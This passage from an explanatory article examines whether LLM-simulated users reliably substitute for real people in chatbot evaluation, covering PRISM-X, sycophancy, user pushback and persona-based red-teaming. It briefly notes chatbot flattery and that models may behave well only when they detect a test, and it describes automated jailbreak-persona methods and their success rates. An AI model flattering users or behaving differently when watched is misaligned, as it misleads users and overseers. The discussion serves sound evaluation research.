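In the large comparison, which used real data, the twins were also only modestly more accurate than the same language model without any personal information. Park's twins may have captured much more about each person, since a two-hour interview covers a lot, but we can't conclude this from an accuracy of 85 per cent.

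In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report better results for twins of 500 people in a long-running German household survey. They tried 60 combinations of model, amount of personal information and other settings, and tested them on 183 questions that the twins had not seen. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent and the best correlation was 0.59.

That correlation may not be comparable with 0.20, because researchers commonly calculate such correlations in two ways. A correlation across people takes one question and measures whether the people who score high have twins who score high. A correlation across questions takes one person and measures whether the twin gives high and low answers to the same questions as that person. A high correlation across questions is much easier to achieve, because most people agree that family matters and theft is wrong, and a twin can get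 those answers right without any information about the person it copies. The developer of a personalised assistant needs the correlation across people.

### PRISM-X

Surveys are also some distance from what a preference model has to predict, which is how people judge a chatbot's answers. PRISM-X tested twins on that task. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries had rated chatbot answers for a dataset called PRISM, and had described themselves, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of them to compare four models without knowing which was which:

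- an ordinary Llama model
- the same model, fine-tuned on the pooled preferences of everyone in PRISM
- a fine-tuned model that also used what it had learned from each person's own ratings
- a Llama model with no extra training, whose prompt described the person

Each participant completed four rounds of conversation, covering a subject of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated them. Participants preferred the fine-tuned models. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the personalised one 5.8 points above the ordinary model and the pooled one 4.3 points above it. They rated the model with a description of them in its prompt 3.6 points below the ordinary model.

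Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing a "twin" of each participant. A plain persona prompt gave GPT-4o the person's demographics and what they had written about their values and wishes. In the judgement condition, the twin read the person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the dynamic condition, the twin received only the instructions for the round, held its own conversations and then ranked the models.

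| | Judgement condition | Dynamic condition | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the human results for the four models | 0.99 | 0.98 | – | 0 |
| Agreement with the person's ranking (Kendall's tau) | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Same favourite as the person | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% | 25% |
| First-listed model ranked top | 33.8% | 44.9% | 24.1% | 25% |

### Right about the models, wrong about the people

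The top row of the table compares overall results. Kirk and colleagues summarised all the rankings with a Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. Each chatbot i gets a worth wᵢ, and:

P(chatbot i comes first) = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

The worths from the simulated rankings correlated almost perfectly with those from the human rankings. A developer using either simulation would have correctly judged whether fine-tuning had helped.

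But four chatbots are very few for a correlation. If they were a random sample of the chatbots a developer might compare, the usual formula would give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The judgement condition also put the two fine-tuned models in the wrong order. This error is small, since people had barely distinguished between them, but a developer of personalised models would want to measure that difference.

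Kendall's tau measures individual agreement. Four chatbots form six pairs, and for each person:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

A tau of 0.22 means that the twin ordered about 61 per cent of the pairs the same way as the person, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the dynamic condition, the twin matched the person's order on about 56 per cent of pairs.

The human figure of 0.57, or about 79 per cent of pairs, compares each person's ranking with the ratings that person gave in the same round, so it measures how consistently people expressed a preference on two scales within a short time. If they had ranked the same conversations again a month later, the figure might have been lower, and the twins would have looked less poor by comparison.

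The dynamic condition is also at a disadvantage because its twins ranked different conversations from the ones the people had held. Someone who had asked about remote work instead of abortion might have preferred a different model, so the fairer comparison is 0.22 against 0.57.

Dividing these results by human consistency, as Park and colleagues did, makes them depend heavily on the measure used. The judgement condition reaches 39 per cent of the human level on tau and 58 per cent on choosing the same favourite, where random guessing would reach 36 per cent.

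Poor individual judgements can still produce an accurate overall result because the errors cancel out. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer assistant A to assistant B, and a simulator picks A for a random 60 per cent of their twins. The simulated share is exactly right, but the twins match their people only 52 per cent of the time:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

That is good enough for choosing one assistant for everybody, but useless for testing whether a personalised assistant suits each person.

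### First place in the list

Some of the twins' judgements depended on where a chatbot appeared in the list. In the dynamic condition, the twins ranked the first-listed chatbot top 44.9 per cent of the time and the last-listed 7.2 per cent. People showed a much weaker preference in the other direction, ranking the last-listed chatbot top 28.6 per cent of the time.

Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so no chatbot benefited overall. A developer who always listed her new assistant first might see it beat three equally good rivals in about 45 per cent of trials and conclude that it was much better. Randomising prevents that mistake but doesn't make any individual judgement more accurate. She could improve individual judgements by asking each twin four times, with every chatbot in every position once, and combining the rankings.

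The twins' preferences among answers were closer to people's. GPT-5.4 graded the chatbots' replies for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10, and Kirk and colleagues estimated how each trait affected a chatbot's chance of coming top. One extra point of sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.18, and 100 extra characters multiplied them by 1.15. Neither effect differed significantly between people and twins. The exception was relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend. People rewarded it, but twins in the dynamic condition did not.

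Whether it helps for twins to share users' biases depends on what the developer uses the twins for. A twin that rates flattery as highly as users do is better for predicting what users will reward, but it is no better than they are at detecting when an assistant has become too flattering.

### How twins talk

The twins resembled people much less in conversation. They chose familiar policy debates such as work–life balance, universal basic income and remote work. Only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to Britain. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to safety training that discourages a model from raising such subjects. Only people discussed the assassination of Charlie Kirk, which happened after GPT-4o's training data ended.

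The twins' style was different as well. GPT-5.4 graded the users' messages on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (informal, short, with mistakes) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Sycophancy towards the chatbot | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Disclosure of personal values and experiences | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Persona parroting | 1.4 | 3.6 |

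Persona parroting occurs when a simulated user repeats its persona prompt instead of acting on it. A model simulating a school caretaker might write, "As a 58-year-old school caretaker who dislikes being talked down to, I would appreciate your thoughts on antibiotics." A real caretaker is more likely to write "got a cold, can i take last years antibiotics".

Parroting makes a personalised assistant's task too easy. The assistant is supposed to work out from ordinary messages that Marta wants plain language and no condescension, but the simulated Marta states this outright, so an assistant that only followed explicit requests could pass the test.

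GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that there are better methods than a plain persona prompt, including training a model to simulate users. But newer models behave in some of the same ways. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took 1,000 real chatbot conversations, each devoted to one task, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when its persona was just "a human user", and 2,102 when it had a persona designed for the task. Simulated users also disclosed more about themselves and gave much more positive feedback. UserLM, the one simulator trained on real users' messages, wrote less than real users did, at 90 words.

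### Flattery that feeds back

A longer conversation gives the user and chatbot more chances to influence each other. Kirk and colleagues took conversations with at least three user messages and graded each message separately for sycophancy. They then tested whether one side's sycophancy predicted how sycophantic the other side's next message would be, after controlling for the other side's earlier sycophancy.

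| Effect of one extra point of sycophancy on the other side's next message | With people | With twins |
|---|---|---|
| From chatbot to user | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| From user to chatbot | +0.15 | −0.08 |

With real people, more flattery from either the user or the chatbot was followed by more from the other. With twins, more flattery from the user was followed by slightly less from the chatbot. Friendliness showed a similar difference, as the chatbot sought a relationship more in its next message after real users sought one, but less after twins did.

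These are statistical associations, since nobody randomly assigned users to flatter the chatbot. The twins were also much more flattering than people from their first response, and a chatbot may react differently to that much flattery. Either way, a developer who used these twins to study whether an assistant and its user encourage each other's flattery could conclude that the assistant curbs it, when in real conversations the assistant does the opposite.

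### The target model changes too

Psychologists use the term "reactivity" for a change in people's behaviour caused by measuring it. A target model can be reactive even if it doesn't detect the measurement, because its replies depend on the text it receives, and simulated users write different text from real users.

In PRISM-X, the same four chatbots were more sycophantic with twins than with people, by 0.41 points on the scale from 1 to 10. They were also 0.85 points more specific and 1.25 points more opinionated. For comparison, the fine-tuned chatbots were 0.50 points more sycophantic than the others when they talked to people. Replacing people with twins therefore changed the chatbots' sycophancy almost as much as fine-tuning had. (The higher average is compatible with the negative feedback in the table above, which describes changes from one message to the next.)

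This makes it hard to interpret an absolute result from a simulated conversation. If the developer finds that her assistant scores 4 for sycophancy with simulated users, she doesn't know what it would score with real ones. Starting each conversation with a real message may not fix this. When Kirk and colleagues had each twin begin with the person's own opening message, the twins reproduced people's preferences no better than in the dynamic condition.

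Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an assistant failed for different reasons with simulated customers than with people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles orders and returns for an imaginary shop, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customers. They examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The assistant alone was to blame for 49 per cent of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24 per cent of those with people. Customers caused most of the failures with people, by misunderstanding something or doing only part of what the task required.

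A developer who saw only the failures with simulated users would work on how well the assistant carries out tasks. Judging from the failures with human users, she should also make it better at noticing when a customer is confused.

The gap also varied between groups. Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks by how often the assistant succeeded with simulated customers, then measured how far its success with real customers differed at each level. The average difference was 11.7 percentage points for Americans who speak Standard American English and 20.3 points for those who speak African American Vernacular English. Some of the mismatch on the hardest tasks could be chance, because an assistant that fails a task in all five simulated runs might still succeed in another, but that doesn't explain why the results differed so much between the two groups on the same tasks.

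A separate problem is that a model might behave well only when it detects a test. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, and Kirk and colleagues cite this work as a parallel concern. The unnatural writing of simulated users could make tests easier to detect. PRISM-X did not test whether its chatbots noticed the difference between simulated and real users, and the chatbots were fairly small Llama models, so it provides no evidence about whether the most advanced models can detect tests.

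### Learning from a user's edits

Results from simulated users can also misrepresent how well an assistant learns. Gao and colleagues (2024) introduced PRELUDE, a test in which an assistant writes a text, a simulated user edits it, and the assistant tries to infer the user's preferences so that its next text needs less editing. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. They don't consider it a faithful replication.

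GPT-4o wrote summaries of Wikipedia articles, and the user revised them for a particular audience, such as children or busy managers. One version of the assistant learned nothing between summaries. A second was given the user's last five edits, and a third kept a written list of the user's preferences and updated it after each edit. Gröner and Chiou measured how similar each summary was to the user's edited version.

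With simulated users, both learning methods beat the version without learning after a single edit, then stopped improving. With people, only the written list produced a significant improvement between the first summary and the last, while showing the assistant earlier edits did not. Gröner and Chiou hesitate to call the list better, because all eight people who used that version seemed to have simply deleted sentences, perhaps because they were tired.

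People and GPT-4o edited the summaries very differently. Summaries for children averaged 88 tokens (words or parts of words) after people edited them and 157 after GPT-4o did. People also used a wider range of words relative to length, although shorter texts usually score higher on that measure. The assistant correctly inferred that one user had "shortened the summary significantly", but because it didn't record how long the summaries were, its later summaries were no shorter.

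Gröner and Chiou excluded people who had finished too quickly or left the first summary unchanged, which left only 30 people in three groups of 8 to 13. The study is too small to establish which learning method works best for people. It is more useful as a lesson in simulation design. In the simulation, GPT-4o was both the writer and the user, so the assistant had to learn what GPT-4o considers suitable for children. That may be much easier for GPT-4o than learning what people consider suitable.

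### Pushing back

A test of sycophancy often depends on what the user does after the assistant disagrees. If a user insists that antibiotics cured her last cold, a sycophantic assistant may give in. The test therefore needs simulated users who insist about as often as real users do.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared the two in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. He or she selected about 1,800 in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, gave the conversation up to that point to a simulator, and compared its next message with the real one. Real users pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time in both cases. The difference between the two effects is:

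(27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points

A developer who compared only the overall rates would see that Luna pushed back too much, but would miss that, on average, it did so just as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant didn't.

What did make a difference was whether the assistant was right. Huang had a language model judge this, with the following results:

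| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19% | 21% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 24% | 49% |
| Endorsed a correct belief | 7% | 16% |
| Endorsed an incorrect belief | 12% | 58% |

In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, simulating the same user, explained what was wrong with it.

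For the developer's test, the top and bottom rows matter most. When the assistant rightly tells Marta that antibiotics won't help, Luna pushes back about as often as a real user. When the assistant wrongly agrees with her, Luna corrects it in 58 of 100 conversations, while real users correct it in 12. If the assistant always withdrew its mistake when someone objected, 42 of the 100 simulated conversations would end with the false belief intact, compared with 88 of the real ones. The simulation would therefore hide more than half of the failures, because Luna's replies reflect a fact that Marta doesn't know.

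Huang tried two remedies. Showing Luna real users' replies to similar messages brought its overall pushback rate closer to theirs, but it still reacted the same way to agreement and disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to respond to whether the assistant agreed, worked better. Its pushback against incorrect endorsements fell from 57 to 41 per cent, which is still far too high, and its pushback against incorrect challenges hardly changed.

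The size of the overall gap is uncertain. After a challenge, 21 per cent of Luna's messages claimed that the assistant had misunderstood the request ("I meant ..."), and about half of those that Huang had checked were really the user insisting. Counting such messages as pushback would reduce the gap from 12 points to between 5 and 8. When a different language model judged 100 of the conversations, it found almost no gap. Luna's tendency to correct mistakes is better supported, since it appeared under every definition of pushback that Huang tried. But the model that judged which positions were correct, GPT-6.1 Sol, is from the same family as Luna, so this result may partly reflect similarities between the two models.

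### Do stronger models simulate people better?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether these problems disappear as language models improve. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customers in τ-bench, then scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its conversational behaviour, its ratings of the assistant and the assistant's success rate matched the human results. Separate groups of people averaged 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

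More capable models tended to score higher within the GPT series, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but in other families they often scored lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. One possible reason is that developers train assistants to be polite, clear and complete, and customers are often none of these. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5 mini to be vaguer and more impatient, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed too much uncertainty, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

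None of the 31 simulators is among the strongest models now available, but Huang's study includes some newer models. Unlike Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement at least as strongly as people do. However, it pushed back after 43 per cent of challenges, about twice the human rate, and after 24 per cent of endorsements, more than twice the human rate. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was closer to the human rates, at 14 and 7 per cent, although Huang tested both Claude models on only 200 conversations.

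A developer has to check a new simulator against people before switching to it, even if it is a better model in every other way. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the assistant on τ-bench's shopping tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The assistant succeeded 67 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded her simulator and her assistant in the same week could have mistaken that nine-point difference for an improvement in the assistant.

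## What simulated people fail to ask or say

Huang and Zhou and colleagues tested simulated users that started from the same conversations or tasks as real people. A developer who red-teams a preference model often has no such conversation or task to start from. She gives the simulator a persona and collects what it writes, so her test leaves out any message the simulator never writes.

### Coverage, diversity and representativeness

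Coverage is the share of real people's messages and reactions that simulated people also produce. Diversity is how much the test messages differ from one another. Representativeness is how closely the frequency of each kind of message matches its frequency among real users.

Suppose that people with a cold and some leftover antibiotics send an assistant four kinds of message, and that the developer can choose between three simulated sets:

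| Kind of message | Real users | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the tablets would help | 50% | 25% | 85% | 25% |
| Insists that they worked last time | 30% | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Admits to having taken some already | 15% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Wants to give them to a child | 5% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Asks about resistant bacteria in technical terms | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Asks about interactions with a named drug | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
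| **Coverage** | | **80%** | **80%** | **100%** |

Sets A and C are equally diverse, but half of Set A consists of messages these users never send. Set B is much less diverse than Set A but has the same coverage. Set C is the best for finding failures, but it isn't representative because it contains five times too many parents. The developer would have to reweight its results before estimating how often real users encounter a failure.

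Let pᵢ be the share of real messages that are of kind i, and qᵢ the share of the simulator's messages that are. A test with n simulated messages then has an expected coverage of:

Σ pᵢ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that kind i turns up at least once. If the simulator writes about giving the tablets to a child once in 10,000 messages, a test with 1,000 messages has about a 10 per cent chance of including that case, and a test with 30,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. If the simulator never writes about it, a larger test doesn't help.

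Coverage also depends on how finely the developer sorts the messages. If she counts everything in the table as "questions about antibiotics", all three sets have 100 per cent coverage. Her categories need to be narrow enough that the target model probably treats messages in the same category alike. She can then draw 200 real messages at random and check whether each has a simulated message in the same category. If 150 of them do, her coverage is about 75 per cent, give or take 6 points. A developer with a new product can't make this estimate because she has no real messages to draw from.

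In Huang's comparison, the simulated users never changed the subject, while real users did so in 6 to 10 per cent of their replies. Huang thinks the prompt probably caused this difference, and a developer's own prompt could easily have the same effect. According to Google Research's *ConvApparel*, simulated users can also be unusually patient, so a test may include no one who gives up.

### Personas that vary an attack

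Automated red-teaming tools try to increase diversity directly. RainbowPlus, for example, takes a list of known harmful requests and has a language model rewrite them repeatedly to fit different categories of risk and styles of attack. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added a description of the person making the request. Some of its personas were red-teaming experts with a professional background and a motive. Others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor, with personal details including age, religion and political views.

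In one study, researchers wrote four personas by hand. In other runs, a language model invented a persona for each request, scored how well it suited that request, and kept it if it scored at least as well as the current one. This procedure selects personas that fit the attack, so it can't produce a sample of the people who use the product.

Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, repeated the experiment on six target models. The success rate in both papers is the share of attempts that drew an answer a language model judged unsafe. The diversity score measures how few words the messages have in common.

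| Personas added to RainbowPlus | Success, 2025 | Diversity, 2025 | Success, 2026 | Diversity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Two hand-written experts | 18%, 28% | 0.49, 0.51 | 21%, 26% | 0.55, 0.58 |
| Two hand-written users | 13%, 13% | 0.60, 0.54 | 14%, 13% | 0.57, 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Generated users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

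The 2025 paper reports improvements of up to 144.1 per cent in attack success rate. That figure compares the best expert persona with RainbowPlus alone. Successes rose from about 220 in 2,000 attempts to about 560, which is about 2.4 times as many and an increase of 17 percentage points. A rise from 1 per cent to 2.4 per cent would also be an improvement of about 140 per cent. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers, so the figure describes one model tested against itself. Across the six models in the later paper, the best gain was 68 per cent.

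Ordinary-user personas generally produced more varied messages than expert ones, and generated users produced the most varied. But in three of the four results for hand-written users, the messages were no more varied than those from RainbowPlus without personas, and in the later paper both hand-written users had a lower attack success rate than RainbowPlus alone. Deng and colleagues suggest that details of someone's life increase variety and that a stated motive makes an attack more likely to succeed.

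Neither paper compared the messages with real ones, so neither measured coverage. A thousand personas who all asked the same question in different words would get a good diversity score. Deng and colleagues say they did not design the method to realistically imitate what people with those backgrounds would do.

The later paper includes some evidence on realism from 11 practitioners who tried the tool. Ten of them wrote a persona based on themselves, and all 11 were surprised by the messages their personas produced. One described some of these as "not necessarily things I would do or say", though plausible and useful for an attack. Another thought most of the messages sounded like outsiders describing a group. The practitioners broadly agreed that the tool should not replace human testers. They came from the researchers' own professional networks and used the tool for about half an hour, so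 their feedback is preliminary, but the ten who based personas on themselves could at least compare the personas with the real people.

### Subjects that a simulator avoids

In PRISM-X, the simulated twins never raised subjects such as abortion, which Kirk and colleagues attribute to safety training. A developer using such twins to test whether her reward model favours agreement on divisive subjects could end up with messages only about milder ones, such as remote work, which would not test this.

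It is hard to show that safety training is the cause. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models with versions altered to stop them refusing requests. Each model predicted a Taiwanese voter's answers to 14 survey questions from the same person's answers to 28 others. With the altered versions, accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points for gpt-oss and 2.3 for Gemma3, and hardly changed for Qwen3.5. It should have risen if safety training were the main obstacle.

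The most sensitive question was where the voter stood between independence for Taiwan and unification with China. Removing the refusals raised Gemma3's accuracy on it from 12.0 to 18.5 per cent but lowered gpt-oss's from 28.2 to 18.6 per cent. It also made the answers from gpt-oss more varied and those from Gemma3 less varied. Ku and colleagues therefore treat safety training as a secondary and tentative explanation for the models' poor results on this question.

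The alteration may have damaged the models in other ways, which would hide some of the benefit. A survey also raises the sensitive subject itself, whereas the twins in PRISM-X could choose what to talk about. Safety training could have little effect on how a simulated person answers a question about abortion and still make her very unlikely to bring up the subject.

If so, the developer can fix much of the problem by putting the subject in the prompt, but she then needs a list of subjects from a source other than the simulator. Three of the practitioners who tried PersonaTeaming suggested using real incidents that a company has recorded.

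### Answers that sound good

People tend to adjust their survey answers toward what others approve of, which researchers call social desirability bias. Simulated people can do this more than real ones. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models answer ten questions from an American election survey as 5,441 simulated respondents. For nine of them, they identified the answer that sounds most supportive or inclusive, such as more public spending to help people pay for health insurance.

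When a question's answers have no natural order, the desirability gap is the share of simulated people who choose the approved answer minus the share of real people who do. If 70 per cent of simulated people and 50 per cent of real people want more spending, the gap is +0.20. When the answers are on a scale, the gap is the simulated average minus the real average, divided by the length of the scale.

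| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Average size of the gap, ignoring its direction | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Change in size after rewording the questions | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Change in size after a request for sincerity | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

All three models leaned towards approved answers on average. The larger Llama model had the smallest average gap, partly because it leaned the other way on some questions, such as gay marriage. On all nine questions the approved answer was also the more left-wing one, so some of the gap may reflect a left-wing bias rather than a tendency to give answers that sound good.

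The rewording replaced "what do you think" with a question about what "this respondent" would think, and made some of the language more neutral. It helped with two of the models, but only the smaller Llama model improved consistently enough across questions to suggest that the improvement would carry over to other questions. The request for sincerity included a promise that nobody would judge the answers. Survey researchers use such promises with people, but this one made GPT-4.1-mini's answers less realistic.

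Similarly, the human practitioners who used PersonaTeaming were more reluctant to write harmful requests in the first person than for an invented character. A developer could therefore try asking the simulator what Marta would write instead of telling it that it is Marta, though Chapala and colleagues tested survey answers, not messages to a chatbot.

If the bias extends to messages, a test will lack messages in which people admit to something. A real user may mention that she took the rest of her son's antibiotics, or that she lied to her doctor about having stopped drinking. The twins in PRISM-X disclosed more about their values and experiences than people did, but a simulator can be talkative and still leave out these admissions. Such admissions matter for a test of flattery because an assistant may be most likely to reassure someone who has just confessed to a mistake.

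### Knowledge that the user would not have

Marta is in the test because she holds a false belief about antibiotics, but the simulator's training data contains the correct answer many times, so it may answer correctly where she would not. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, measured this problem with a reading test, where they could mark every answer. They had 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11, and told six models to answer the same questions in the role of a typical pupil aged 10 or 11. They warned the models in the prompt that the pupil might not always be right.

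The pupils answered 69 per cent of the questions correctly, while the models' scores ranged from 96 to 99 per cent. GPT-5.4 was further from the pupils than the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini, which fits the finding in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants make worse simulators. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian did not solve the problem. Random guessing got only 38 per cent right, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

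A developer testing a tutoring assistant would see about 31 mistakes in every 100 answers from real pupils, but only about 3 from pupils simulated by GPT-5.4. With the simulated pupils, she would have little chance to find out how the assistant responds to a misunderstanding. Asking the simulator for more mistakes would raise the number, but they might not be the mistakes that children make.

Balog and Bakken got closer to the pupils' results by limiting what the model could use. The model first reads the text and records only a few facts from it, to imitate a child's limited working memory, and then has to answer from those notes. For several models, this substantially narrowed the gap with the pupils. Doing the same for Marta is harder, because the fact she is missing is in the model itself and not in a text that the developer can withhold. When Huang told a simulator to use only knowledge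 that the user had shown, it still corrected the assistant far too often.

Too much knowledge also changes the words simulated people use. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, gave eight models the background to 100 searches and had them write 77,004 queries. In one search, someone worries about a friend who visited Britain during the outbreak of mad cow disease. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but one model wrote a query for official guidance on "classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms the user would learn only from the results.

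The researchers also had about 108 real queries for each search, so they could tell unusual human wording from wording that no person had used. They flagged a term if it was prominent in the documents that answered the question but appeared in neither the human queries nor the background. Flagged terms made up 7.4 per cent of the meaningful terms in the simulated queries and occurred in 97 of the 100 searches.

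That percentage probably overestimates how common the problem is in ordinary use. Human checkers confirmed only about 68 per cent of the flagged terms, even by a lenient standard, and two of the five prompts had deliberately included material from the answers. The flagged terms also explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in the overall evaluation results, so the problem may be minor when comparing search engines. It is more serious in a test of flattery, where an assistant may respond differently to someone who writes like a doctor.

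No prompt eliminated these terms, but selecting among the queries afterwards removed 99 per cent of the terms that the method could detect. A developer can filter simulated messages in the same way if she has enough real ones for comparison. Filtering removes messages that real users wouldn't send, but it doesn't add messages they would send that the simulator failed to write. In the antibiotics example, filtering would remove half of Set A and leave its coverage at 80 per cent.

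### What practitioners use instead

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China. Eleven of 15 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the existing ones, which they described as "not accurate" or "not consistent with our needs". One said that detecting harmful content often takes human thinking. These complaints concern automated tools in general, including those that judge content, so they don't show that simulated users had failed.

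The interviews also give little reason to assume that human testers have good coverage. Few testers used research on real users. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, the answers ranged from teenagers to the customers of a shopping site. One team at a social media company checked only the keywords it had received. The interviewees were 26 on average, none was older than 35, and only two were women.

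One interviewee's team surveyed users and learned that older people who had once received false information from an AI system were unlikely to trust it again. Neither a young tester who tries many messages in a row nor an endlessly patient simulated user would discover this. Replacing simulated people with a few colleagues may therefore only change which cases go untested.

### Is it enough to find some failures?

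A red-teamer can reply that she is looking for failures she can fix, not conducting a survey, so each one is worth finding whether or not it is typical.

This is a good answer when the danger comes from deliberate misuse. An attacker needs only one request that works and will keep looking for it. Attackers can also have a language model write their requests, so even a message that no ordinary person would write may be a realistic attack. One practitioner in the PersonaTeaming study similarly distinguished a tool for finding weaknesses to intentional attacks from one for finding what goes wrong in everyday use.

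Most failures of a preference model occur in everyday use. Suppose an assistant wrongly reassures 1,000 users a week. Of these, 400 state a false belief outright, and 600 only mention in passing that they have already started taking the tablets. The simulated users always state their beliefs outright, so the developer finds and completely fixes the first problem. The assistant is now better, but it still wrongly reassures 600 users a week, and her test finds no failures. She may stop testing too early, or spend another month on users who state their beliefs outright because those are the failures her test can measure.

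Training a model only on the failures that simulated users reveal could also cause the opposite failures among users who weren't simulated. Something similar happened when developers curated training data to stop reward models favouring long answers, and some of the models came to favour short wrong ones.

She can get a rough idea of how much she is missing by running a second search with human testers. Suppose that simulated users find 40 distinct failures and human testers find 20, of which 8 are the same. The simulated users found 8 of the testers' 20, or 40 per cent. If they also found 40 per cent of all the failures, the total is:

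40 × 20 / 8 = 100

Together, the two searches found 52 failures, so about 48 remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that a failure found by the first search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both searches will tend to find the obvious failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If neither the simulated users nor the testers would ever mention giving the tablets to a child, the estimate won't include that failure.

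## Searching for failures against a simulated person

A search against simulated people can miss real failures and turn up failures that real people would never experience. Red-teaming tools usually try many candidates and keep the ones that get the strongest reaction. A simulator exaggerates some reactions and understates others, so the search is more likely to keep candidates whose reactions are exaggerated. A simulator that is accurate on average can therefore still mislead a developer who uses it to search.

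### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose the developer wants to know how far an assistant's reply could strengthen Marta's false belief about antibiotics. She has a language model write 1,000 replies, shows each one to the simulated Marta, and records the change in Marta's confidence. For each reply:

simulated effect = true effect + simulator error

The true effect is the change the reply would cause in real people like Marta, compared with an average reply. Suppose that the true effects and the simulator's errors are unrelated, and that both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This simulator would pass many checks, because its errors average zero and its results have a correlation of 0.71 with the true effects.

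The developer now picks the reply with the largest simulated effect. The simulated effects have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. To estimate how much of that is real, she multiplies it by the true effects' share of the variance:

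expected true effect = 4.6 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 2.3

The other 2.3 is simulator error. The search still found a reply far more persuasive than average, but the developer would report twice its true effect. She has probably also missed the most persuasive of the 1,000 replies, whose true effect is about 3.2.

| Replies searched | Winner's simulated effect | Real part | Simulator error | Largest true effect available |
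|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A longer search finds more persuasive replies, but the simulator's error on the winning reply grows as fast as the reply's true effect. Retesting the winner on the same simulator won't reveal the error if the simulator always overreacts to that reply, but testing it on people will. If the developer showed the top 20 replies to enough people to measure each effect precisely, the best of the 20 would have a true effect of about 3.

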